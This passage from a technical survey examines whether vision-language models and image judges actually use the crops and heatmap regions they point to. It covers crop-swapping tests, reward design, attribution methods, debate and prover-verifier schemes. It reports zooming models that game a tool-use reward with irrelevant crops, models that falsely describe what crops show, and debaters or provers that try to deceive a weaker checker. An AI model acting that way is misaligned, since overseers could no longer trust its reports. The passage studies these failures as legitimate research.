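Zooming helps because a model processes a large picture at limited resolution and can lose small details. The crop comes before the answer and its pixels enter the calculation, whereas VIEScore2 lists defective cells after it has written its score. But the crop may not record the evidence the model used, because the original picture usually stays in the input and the model can still take its answer from there. *Thinking with Images as Continuous Actions* (2026), for example, prompts the model to answer "based on the original image and local image".

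### Wrong crops and wrong text

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested how much the answers depend on the crops. They tested two models trained to zoom, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V* Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. Some questions ask about an object's color, for example, and others about the relative position of two objects.

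In one test, Liu and colleagues shifted and resized each box at random so that its overlap with the original was less than a tenth of the two boxes' combined area. They gave the model this wrong crop instead of its own and left the written reasoning unchanged. In the other test, they kept the crop and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and includes a third model that they trained themselves.

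| Model | Original accuracy | Wrong crop | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.00% | −1.05 (p = 0.69) | −13.09 (p = 0.0001) |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 87.43% | −1.64 (p = 0.38) | −8.20 (p = 0.0001) |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 91.10% | −3.66 (p = 0.016) | −17.80 (p < 0.0001) |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which considers only the questions where an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Each p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both directions were equally likely. The DeepEyes result for wrong crops is consistent with four of 191 answers becoming wrong and two becoming right, which could easily happen by chance. On two larger sets of questions, wrong crops changed the accuracy of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner by at most 0.75 points, and none of these changes was significant. Wrong text lowered their accuracy by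 3.16 to 13.25 points, and every drop was significant.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the crops and rely on the text. But the changes to the text and the crops were not equivalent. GPT-4o had to replace the correct detail with one of the wrong answer options everywhere it appeared. If the reasoning said that a cart was green, the edited version might say that it was black, which was one of the wrong options. The edited text therefore supported a particular wrong answer, while the wrong crop usually just didn't show the cart. A fairer comparison would use a crop in which the cart had been repainted black.

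Because the text stays unchanged, the crop test measures only the crop's direct effect on the answer and misses any effect that passed through the text. If the reasoning already states that the cart is green, the model can repeat this whatever the new crop shows, even if it originally learned the color from the correct crop.

Many of the original crops were also poor, so the test often replaced one unhelpful crop with another. GPT-4o could answer the question from Pixel-Reasoner's crops alone in only 40.98% of cases, although Pixel-Reasoner was right in 87.43%. So in at least 46% of cases, Pixel-Reasoner answered correctly after choosing a crop that was not enough for GPT-4o. People who repeated these assessments agreed with GPT-4o about 90% of the time.

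### Rewards for zooming

Liu and colleagues blame how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct answers and for including crops in its reasoning, regardless of what the crops showed. A model that could already answer from the full photograph lost no reward by cropping an irrelevant area.

They supported this diagnosis by training the same starting model with different rewards. When they rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting, 28.82% of the crops on V* Bench were sufficient for GPT-4o to answer the question. When they added Pixel-Reasoner's reward for using the zoom tool, the figure fell to 7.94%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, similarly found that rewarding zooms made them more frequent but not more accurate.

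Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, ViRL, which rewards boxes that overlap with annotated evidence. The resulting model's crops were on target 87.3% of the time, compared with 57% for DeepEyes. But like the pointing game, this reward does not measure whether the model uses what is inside the box.

### The smallest sufficient crop

Liu and colleagues chose a reward that needs no annotated boxes. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the question, the crops and their coordinates, but not the full photograph. If it answers correctly, the crops count as sufficient, and smaller crops earn more. The total reward for a response $y$ is

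$$r(y) = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\, r_s\, r_m, \qquad r_m = \frac{\bar{I}}{I(y)}$$

where $r_s$ is 1 if the second model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. $I(y)$ is the number of image tokens that the crops add to the input, and $\bar{I}$ is the average of this number over several responses to the same question. The researchers cap $r_m$ at 2. Suppose one response crops only the hand and adds 100 tokens, while another crops the whole window and adds 300. The average is 200, so $r_m$ is 2 for the first and 0.67 for the second. If both crops are sufficient, they earn an extra 1.0 and 0.33. A crop of the sky earns nothing extra, however small it is.

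Without the size term, the model learned to "crop" the entire photograph, usually twice. With it, the crops covered about 4% of the photograph on average, and 75.92% of them were sufficient for GPT-4o.

The crops became much better, but the evidence that the model used them is modest. On V* Bench, wrong crops lowered its accuracy by 3.66 points, with seven of 191 answers changing from right to wrong. When Liu and colleagues replaced the crops with random noise or masked the relevant object inside them, accuracy fell by 3.14 and 2.62 points, and neither drop was significant. Wrong crops also had no significant overall effect on the two larger sets.

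The reward checks whether the second model can answer from the crop, not whether the first model used the crop to answer. The first model could therefore find the answer in the full photograph and still learn to draw a tight box around the right object. The same could happen in *Learning Where to Look* (2026), where a second model rates the evidence in each zoom as −1, 0 or 1.

### Redundant crops and false reports

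The original crop may have contributed to an answer even if the answer stays the same when the crop is replaced with a wrong one. The full picture and the crop may each have been enough, like the two flaws that each kept a score low in the occlusion example. To test whether the crop contributed to the train-window judge's answer, someone could edit the hand independently in the full picture and in the crop, and have the judge write its reasoning afresh after receiving the crop. The table shows the expected scores for three simplified judges.

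| Hand in the full picture | Hand in the crop | Judge uses only the crop | Judge uses only the full picture | Either flaw is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fingers | Six fingers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Six fingers | Five fingers | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Five fingers | Six fingers | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Five fingers | Five fingers | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Unlike changing only the crop (second row), repairing only the full picture (third row) can distinguish a judge that ignores the crop from one that gets the same evidence from both the crop and the full picture.

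A model should describe a crop accurately even when the crop is redundant. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* by replacing a model's first crop and examining what the model wrote next. The replacement either showed the object in question or came from a random area without it.

| Model | Reports the object when it is absent | Denies the object when it is present |
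|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes wrote that the object was visible in almost every crop, whatever the crop showed. It may have been drawing on the full photograph, but its descriptions of the crops were often false. CodeV made the opposite error, although its training had rewarded zooming in on the right region. A correct box therefore doesn't guarantee a correct description of what is in it.

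Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to training questions that a model can answer without zooming. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy on V* Bench without the zoom tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its false reports of absent objects rose from 51.7% to 100%. They therefore trained FaithTwI on questions where the correct crop improved its accuracy, and updated the selection as it learned. On high-resolution photographs, FaithTwI answered 77.3% of questions correctly with the tool and 71.5% without it. DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV gained at most 3.0 points from zooming and sometimes did worse.

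But the selection of questions explains little of FaithTwI's improvement in describing crops. The rate of false reports was still only 7.4% without both the selection and an accompanying reward for answering without the tool when possible, whereas it was 96.3% without an initial round of training on 1,000 worked examples. Some of those examples showed how to recover from a crop that missed the object, which is very close to what the test measures.

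### Masking evidence and tracing tokens

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) applies an intervention during training to find out where a model's reasoning depends on the picture. The model first learns to direct most of the attention from a special token, placed before its reasoning, to regions that annotators have boxed. In the next stage, the developers mask those regions and compare the model's predictions for each piece of its written response:

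$$D_t = D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, \tilde{p}_t)$$

Here $p_t$ gives the probability of every possible next token at position $t$ with the original picture, and $\tilde{p}_t$ gives the same probabilities with the masked picture. $D_t$ is zero if masking changes nothing and grows as the predictions diverge. In a judge's response, the word "six" might have a high $D_t$ when the hand is masked, while "the" would probably have a low one. Measuring $D_t$ at the "4" would test whether the score itself depends on the hand, although the judge could mistake the mask for a new defect.

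The training then gives an extra reward to correct answers when tokens with high $D_t$ direct at least about twice as much attention to the picture as other tokens do. This raised average accuracy on seven sets of questions to 51.3%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same examples. But higher accuracy does not show that the model uses the boxed evidence, and neither does earning the extra reward, which counts attention to any part of the picture. *Faithful-MR1* distinguishes perceiving evidence from using it, because a model can describe a detail correctly and later contradict it in its reasoning.

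Causal tracing intervenes inside the network instead. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, add noise to a picture and then restore one image token at one layer to its original state. The token's causal contribution is

$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{corr}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corr}}}$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$, $s_{\text{corr}}$ and $s_{\text{patch}}$ are the model's scores for the original picture, the noisy picture and the noisy picture with the token restored. If noise lowers a score from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring one token raises it to 0.27, that token's contribution is 0.7.

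In 100 examples with CLIP, the correlation between a token's contribution and its patch's overlap with the target object was only 0.062. In six larger models, it ranged from −0.022 to 0.091. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that influential tokens often lie outside the object. Because attention mixes information between tokens, this does not mean that the models used evidence from outside the object.

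The overlap measure also makes the mismatch look larger in individual cases. It divides the shared area by the combined area, so a small patch entirely inside an object 20 times its size scores 0.05. One example token, with a contribution of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, could therefore lie almost entirely on the object. Other influential tokens had no overlap. The results are a reason not to assume that influential tokens show where the evidence is, but they do not test the boxes that models write.

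### Judges that zoom before scoring

A question such as "What color is the cart?" is about one object, so a single crop can contain everything needed to answer it, but a quality score depends on the whole picture. A small crop of a six-fingered hand may be enough to justify rejecting a picture, while accepting one requires checking all of it for flaws. A reward for the smallest sufficient crop would therefore suit rejections better than acceptances. The crop-swapping test is easier to transfer to quality scoring, and a judge's score could reveal smaller effects than a right or wrong answer does.

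Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zoom-IQA*, describe a model that scores photographs and can crop an area before giving its score. When they always cropped the center instead of the area the model chose, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.938 to 0.898 on one collection of photographs and from 0.797 to 0.743 on another. The choice of crop therefore seems to affect the model's accuracy. But a center crop is a milder change than a deliberately wrong crop, since it may include much of the area the model would have chosen. Also, if the center-crop version was trained separately, the comparison is between two models rather than two crops given to the same model.

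The researchers also checked the training examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for Zoom-IQA. They gave Gemini part of its reasoning, once with the photograph and once without it, and compared the outputs. If the two were too similar, they discarded the example, because the text alone was enough to reproduce the result. A developer could test a finished judge in the same way, by removing the picture and checking whether the written reasoning still leads to the same score.

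In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) changed whole pictures rather than crops. They asked a model to list its observations before choosing the better of two responses, and gave it either the correct pictures, pictures from other examples or a blank gray square. With the wrong or blank pictures, its accuracy fell to near chance. Its verdicts therefore depended on the pictures, but the test doesn't show which part of a picture mattered. They also train their judge to reverse its preference when the responses switch places, and concede that this could in principle reward "consistency theater", in which coherent reasoning has nothing to do with the picture.

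A crop can lower a judge's score regardless of what it shows. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-Probe* that a judge trained only on crops of damaged areas learned to associate cropping with low quality. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.578 with human scores on high-resolution pictures, compared with 0.801 when the training crops also included undamaged areas. A judge with this bias might zoom in on a normal hand and lower the picture's score because it had zoomed. To detect this, a tester could replace the crop of the hand with a crop of a flawless area and have the judge finish its reasoning. If the score stayed just as low, but rose when the judge received no crop, the cropping itself would be the likely cause.

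## What a location can and cannot say about a judgment

Suppose the judge of the train-window picture passes every test so far. Repairing the marked hand raises the picture's score from 4 to 8, and repairing anything else leaves it at 4, so the verdict depended on the hand. The user still doesn't know which property of the hand lowered the score, or what the judge would have accepted instead. Many other faults have no specific location to mark.

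### What pointing leaves open

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein imagines someone explaining the made-up word "tove" by pointing to a pencil and saying "this is tove". The listener could take the word to mean "pencil", "round", "wood", "one" or "hard". He returned to the problem in a later passage, which Shawver reprints with a commentary in *Aphorism 31-38 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. There he asks the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its color and its number, though the gesture may be exactly the same each time.

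Wittgenstein answers that the circumstances, including what happens before and after the gesture, settle what someone is pointing at. Saying "This is the king" explains a chess piece only to someone who already knows what a piece in a game is. Shawver adds that pointing alone will not teach an untrained person to see a tumor on an X-ray.

The philosopher W. V. Quine described a harder case, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit, but it could also mean the attached parts of a rabbit, which are in the same place whenever anyone points. Similarly, a sixth finger on the hand adds a gap between fingers, and the red squares cover both the finger and the gap.

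If a rejection notice included the reason "wrong number of fingers", the squares would be enough to find the fault. A heatmap usually comes with only the verdict. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts that a heatmap can show which parts of a picture a classifier ignores, but objects that it leaves out how the classifier uses the rest. In one example, the heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute" on the same picture. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't notice that a wrong label can produce essentially the same map.

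In medical images, a good cue and a bad one can be in the same place. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review of heatmaps and other explanations, lists surgical staples, skin markings and pen annotations among the features that heatmaps highlight because they correlate with a disease in the training data. If a doctor has drawn a pen line around a mole, a heatmap that highlights that area could mean that the model used either the mole or the ink.

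Expertise helps only if the expert knows which properties to consider. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians studied heatmaps from a model that infers a person's sex from a recording of the heartbeat. They could not name any clinically meaningful waveform that the model consistently responded to. Doctors do not know how to infer sex from such recordings, so they had little to compare the highlighted areas with.

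Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that when current explanation methods fail, they can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommend validating medical models thoroughly and caution against requiring explanations. Validation can show how often a judge is right about hands, which may matter more to a hospital or a service than any single explanation, but it doesn't tell the user what was wrong with a particular hand.

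### Adding the property to the map

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, tried to identify the property that a location leaves out. They begin with a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. For three people, the heatmap highlights the area around the eyes, but the model puts them in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. According to their analysis, the model responded to large irises and round eyes in the first face, to visible whites and eyebrows in the second, and to wrinkles in the third.

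Their method, called CRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and distributes it backward through the network. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each unit $i$ that feeds into it receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the amount that $i$ contributed to $j$'s input and $z_j$ is the total. CRP does the same, but at a chosen layer it keeps the relevance of one channel and sets the others to zero. The result is a heatmap for that channel alone. The ordinary heatmap is the sum of these maps, which is why it can hide a difference between two judges:

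| Channel | Points lost at the hand, judge A | Points lost at the hand, judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Finger-like shapes | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Waxy texture | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **Ordinary heatmap** | 3 | 3 |

Someone still has to find out what each channel responds to. For each channel, Achtibat and colleagues collect the pictures in which it was most relevant to the model's output, crop them to the relevant parts, and ask a person to name what they have in common. For a bird called the northern flicker, the ordinary map mainly highlighted the head. The separate maps highlighted a red spot and black eyes on the head, but the most relevant property was the dotted texture of the plumage.

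Researchers choose the names from their impression of the examples, so naming has the same ambiguity as pointing. A row of round red patches could illustrate "red", "round" or "red spot". One channel helped a classifier recognize safes by a watermark printed across the photographs. The same channel also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiderwebs, so the name "watermark" would have fit only some of the pictures.

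Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could use the maps. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the picture and another to ignore it, then asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
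| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP clearly helped, but a border has its own location, so a good ordinary heatmap could also have been enough. A stricter test would use two properties that share a location, such as the number of fingers and the texture of their skin.

A developer can also find the property by editing the picture. One edit could give the hand five fingers but keep the waxy skin, and another could keep the six fingers but make the skin natural. If only the first edit raises the score, the number of fingers mattered. This works only for properties that someone has thought of, but CRP can suggest others. An edit can then check those suggestions without relying on the assumptions that CRP inherits from its propagation rule.

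### Rejected rather than what?

"Why did the judge reject this picture?" leaves out the alternative. The user may want to know why the judge rejected the picture instead of accepting it, or why it reported an extra finger instead of fused fingers. Suppose the judge scores each possible report and chooses the highest, and the parts of the picture contribute as follows:

| Part | Extra finger | Fused fingers | No fault | Extra finger minus no fault | Extra finger minus fused fingers |
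|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other five fingers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sixth finger | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns are both accurate maps of the same verdict. The other five fingers are the hottest part of one map and have no heat in the other, because they support "extra finger" and "fused fingers" equally. If the judge gives only a single score, the contrast between rejection and acceptance needs no separate map, since whatever counts toward one counts against the other. Contrasting two faults requires a judge that scores them separately.

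*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the questions that a heatmap might answer. A question can be about one answer ("Why husky?") or a contrast ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and it can concern a single class or a whole group, such as dogs. Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the picture shows a dog or a cat. A user who doesn't know which question a map answers could easily misread it.

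They propose four measures, all of them versions of the deletion test that black out the hottest 10% to 90% of the pixels in steps. For a map of why the classifier favors class $B$ over class $A$, the measure is

$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the picture without the hottest fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels, $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the probabilities of the two classes, and AUC is the area under the resulting curve. If the map has found what separates the classes, $A$ should gain on $B$ as those pixels disappear. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. IIA, which three of the researchers had helped to develop, combines gradients from several layers.

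| Question | What the measure records | IIA | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | Gap between the two classes | 25.07 | 22.64 | 13.48 |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | Fall for the class, rise for its group | 5.38 | 4.52 | 2.68 |
| Why a car? | Average fall across the group | 46.17 | 42.58 | 27.64 |
| Why a car and not a truck? | Fall for one group, rise for the other | 36.42 | 32.51 | 23.53 |

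Each row measures a different quantity, so the higher numbers in the last two rows do not support Elisha and colleagues' conclusion that groups are easier to explain than single classes. The scale is also puzzling. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so the average fall per class in a group of five cannot exceed 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Yet the average falls in the table reach 46.17, even though the groups are supposed to come from categories with at least five members.

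The ranking of the methods is more informative, but it hardly changes with the question. With this network, the five methods Elisha and colleagues tested came in the same order on all four measures, and IIA also came first on the ordinary deletion test. IIA came only third on an older contrastive measure. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that the older measure is flawed, but it could equally mean that the measures use different standards for a good contrastive map.

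Each question also had a map designed for it. To find out how much a user loses by getting the wrong map, someone would have to test the "Why a sports car?" map on the question about the convertible.

Some contrasts do not depend on location. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that respond to buttons and keys. Two that represent round buttons counted in favor of "remote control" and against "laptop", while one that represents keyboard keys did the reverse. The buttons were the important area of the picture in both cases, and the classifier distinguished the devices by the buttons' shape.

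### Which faults have a place

How much a region can show also depends on the kind of fault. The table sorts some possible complaints about a generated picture.

| Kind of fault | Example | What a region can show |
|---|---|---|
| Local flaw | Melted skin on the woman's cheek | The flaw |
| Relation between parts | A shadow on the same side as the sun | Both parts, without the relation |
| Too many objects | Five cups where the prompt asked for four | The fault, if it includes all five cups |
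| Too few objects | Three cups where the prompt asked for four | The three cups, but not that there are no others |
| Missing object | No dog on the platform | The fault only if the dog had a fixed place |
| Statistic of the whole frame | Unnaturally even grain | A sample |

Heatmaps work best for local flaws, because the evidence is in one place and a viewer can inspect it there. If a shadow doesn't match the sun, a faithful map might highlight both. Each could look perfect on its own, and the viewer would have to work out that the judgment was based on the mismatch between them.

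Removal tests give odd results when a judgment depends on a count. If a judge accepts a hand with five fingers and rejects one with more, removing any one finger from a six-fingered hand reverses the verdict. An occlusion map would mark all six equally, since no particular finger is the extra one. If the hand has seven fingers, removing any one leaves six, so the judge still rejects the hand and the map is blank.

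If a picture is supposed to contain four cups, pointing to five is enough to show that there are too many, but showing that there are only three requires checking the rest of the picture for a fourth.

Marking a location can explain a judgment that an object is missing when the object has an expected place. If a shirt is missing a button, a mark on the gap in the row shows the fault to anyone who knows shirts. The dog in the prompt could have stood anywhere on the platform. A heatmap may highlight the empty platform, but it would highlight the same area for a missing suitcase, so the highlight doesn't show what is missing.

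The last kind of fault involves the whole input at once, like the file-format shortcut in the detector of forged photographs. Something similar may have happened with the heartbeat recordings, which the model processed ten seconds at a time. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* suggests that this spread the heat over many beats, and that averaging the beats into one before training might make the maps easier to read. An even grain across an image has no repeating unit to average, so a sentence would describe it better than a map.

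### Regions that another party can check

A region can be useful evidence even if it explains nothing about the judge, because a reviewer can check the marked hand without trusting the judge that marked it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method that builds on this, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge who cannot see or understand everything they can. The weaker judge is called the checker below, to avoid confusion with the image judge.

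In one imagined debate, Alice says a picture shows a cat, marks a small rectangle, and says its center is the cat's green eye. Bob lies and says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The rectangle becomes evidence once a debater says what is there, and the checker can trust the pixel because neither side can alter it.

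### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested a simpler version without language. The checker was a network trained to recognize handwritten digits from four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels. Two players saw the whole digit and took turns revealing nonzero pixels, one arguing for the true label and the other for a false one. The checker then chose whichever of the two labels it scored higher. A search program with full access to the checker played both sides, simulating 10,000 continuations before each move.

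| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change the label | Debate, liar commits to a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures are the share of digits for which the checker reached the right answer. In the last column, the checker chose between only two labels, which made its task easier, but the liar could try all nine false labels and won if any succeeded. In the middle column, the checker chose among all ten labels, and any mistake counted as a win for the liar. The honest player still had an advantage there, though a smaller one. Making the liar commit to a label in advance helps the honest player, who then has only one false label to refute.

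The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 is easy to pass off as an 8 because most of its strokes also fit an 8. The honest player's best reply would be to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. But the rules allowed players to reveal only nonzero pixels, which excluded black ones, so the honest player couldn't show that a stroke was missing.

The experiment assumes that one player is honest and knows the answer, and that the checker is already fairly good. Irving and colleagues kept the checker fixed because training it together with the players would have required the true answers that debate is supposed to provide. People may be harder to help than the network used as the checker. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of debates in which the two sides quote from a text, reports that earlier debates of one or two turns did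 not significantly improve human judges' accuracy.

Debate can also reduce a dispute over some counts to a single region. Irving and colleagues describe a way to check a claimed count of the prime numbers below some limit. Alice states the total and the totals for the two halves of the range, Bob picks the half where he thinks she is wrong, and they repeat this until one number is left, which the checker tests. The same procedure could settle how many cups are in a picture. A grid of 16 by 16 cells takes eight halvings, provided no cup lies across a boundary. If the service finds no dog in a picture, it can only report that there is none, but a user who disagrees can refute the report by marking the dog.

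### Finding a blue plus

The checker can also learn what to accept. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used pictures of 10 by 10 red and blue pixels, each containing one plus sign, either red or blue. One network, the prover, sees the whole picture and always tries to persuade a second network, the verifier, that the plus is blue. The verifier can examine only parts of the picture. It uses a message from the prover to decide where to look, and is trained to give the correct answer.

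After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise it sent the position of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier checked that patch and rejected it. Anil and colleagues tested whether the verifier was really checking by freezing it and training the prover further against it. They also optimized the messages directly to make the verifier accept.

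| Verifier trained with | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, stronger prover | False claims rejected, optimized messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prover that always argues for blue | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| A prover that always helps | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's tables label the last two columns precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, but its text also calls them specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Only specificity makes sense, because a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have a precision of zero. The second verifier could be deceived every time, even though it had worked well with its own helpful prover. A region is therefore weak evidence if its verifier has only ever dealt with helpful provers.

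These are best-case results, because the verifier's performance fluctuated during training and Anil and colleagues report the best moment of the best of four runs. They also proved that it matters who chooses a strategy first. A prover that chooses first does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier chooses first, before it sees the picture, the stable outcomes are exactly the reliable ones. The proof assumes that a reliable way of checking exists and that the verifier can carry it out, which is plausible for a blue plus but less so for "this picture looks artificial".

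### A guarantee with conditions

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) quantifies how informative such regions are. Its classifier, Arthur, receives only a selected part of the input. Merlin selects parts meant to lead Arthur to the correct class, while Morgana selects parts meant to lead it to the wrong one. Arthur's input does not show which of them selected the part, and Arthur may answer "don't know".

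The guarantee concerns precision, which has its own meaning here. Take a region that Merlin selected from one picture, and look at all the pictures that contain the same region. Precision is the average probability that such a picture belongs to the same class as the first. For two classes,

$$\text{precision} \ \ge\ 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

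where $\epsilon_c$ is Arthur's failure rate with Merlin's regions and $\epsilon_s$ is the rate at which Morgana fools it, each for the worse of the two classes. $B$ is the imbalance between the classes, and $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success with Merlin's at finding the same persuasive regions.

The remaining quantity, $\kappa$, depends on how regions are distributed in the data. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with an example in which $\kappa$ is 6. The first class, "one fish or many fruits", has six pictures with a different fish in each and one picture with six fruits. The second, "one fruit or many fish", has six pictures with one of those fruits in each and one picture with all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish doesn't help identify the class. Yet Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which works for 12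 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can exploit this strategy only in the two pictures that contain six items.

Suppose Arthur fails with 5% of Merlin's regions and Morgana fools it 2% of the time, with $\alpha = B = 1$. If $\kappa$ is 1, the precision is at least 93%. The guarantee falls to 84% if $\kappa$ is 6, and to 44%, which is below chance, if $\kappa$ is 50. Nobody can currently confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a realistic collection of pictures. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound calculated by assuming that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ do not weaken it, but the bound was far below the measured precision when the regions were very small.

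Wäldchen and colleagues used census records to test what Morgana adds. They trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin show it one attribute of each person, and penalized Merlin for showing the person's sex. When Morgana had no influence on the training, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could tell them apart by which attribute it received. Jointly trained selectors and predictors can develop the same kind of code. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana, Merlin showed the person's sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped this, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%.

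Debate lacks this protection. In a dataset built by Wäldchen and colleagues, every region appears equally often in both classes, yet a checker who sees both players' regions together can always name the right class by following a convention agreed with the honest player. Their guarantee requires Arthur to judge Morgana's regions separately from the honest player's.

A precise region may still be a shortcut. If every wolf in the data stands in snow and no husky does, a patch of snow has perfect precision, and Morgana cannot find one in a husky picture. The guarantee covers which regions occur with which class in the data, so a reviewer still has to decide whether snow is an acceptable reason for the judgment.

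A checkable region can also justify an answer without explaining how anyone reached it. In the digit debates, the researchers gave the honest player the true label, and Merlin likewise receives the correct class before selecting a region. Both look for a region that will persuade someone else.

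## What people conclude from a highlighted region

A moderator who reviews the rejection of the train-window picture sees red squares over the woman's hand. The squares might make the moderator more willing to rely on the judge, help them decide correctly about this picture, or help them understand the judge well enough to predict what it will do with the next one. These outcomes are trust, the accuracy of the joint decision, and understanding of the model, and experiments with people show that a highlight can improve one without improving the others.

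### Predicting a classifier from its heatmaps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding by asking people to predict a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analyzed responses from about 240 for each of three tasks. Each person studied three sets of five pictures along with the classifier's answers. After each set, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures.

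Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups also saw heatmaps while studying, with a different attribution method for each group. A control group saw maps computed without the classifier, and a baseline group saw no maps. Nobody saw maps during the tests, because people could get the answer from a map without learning anything about the classifier.

The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the baseline group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

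| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Half of the answers people saw were wrong, so being able to identify the animals didn't help people predict them. With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted about 82% of the answers, compared with 62% without maps. The second classifier distinguished two plant families with similarly shaped leaves, and several methods helped people predict its answers too. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped people predict when.

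Colin and colleagues think the maps failed for the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. Highlighting the snow is enough to reveal that a classifier uses the background, but highlighting a fox's ear doesn't reveal which ear shape the classifier associates with which fox. They support this with their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, this pattern depends heavily on comparing just three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

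Colin and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy with the control maps. The control group did slightly worse than the baseline group on two tasks and slightly better on the third. These results are weak evidence for the conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

The methods with the best deletion scores were not the most useful to people, and some of the least useful methods had excellent scores. Faithfulness may still matter to users, since the deletion test is an unreliable measure of it and the six kinds of maps also differed in how coarse and cluttered they looked.

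### Moving the highlight off its target

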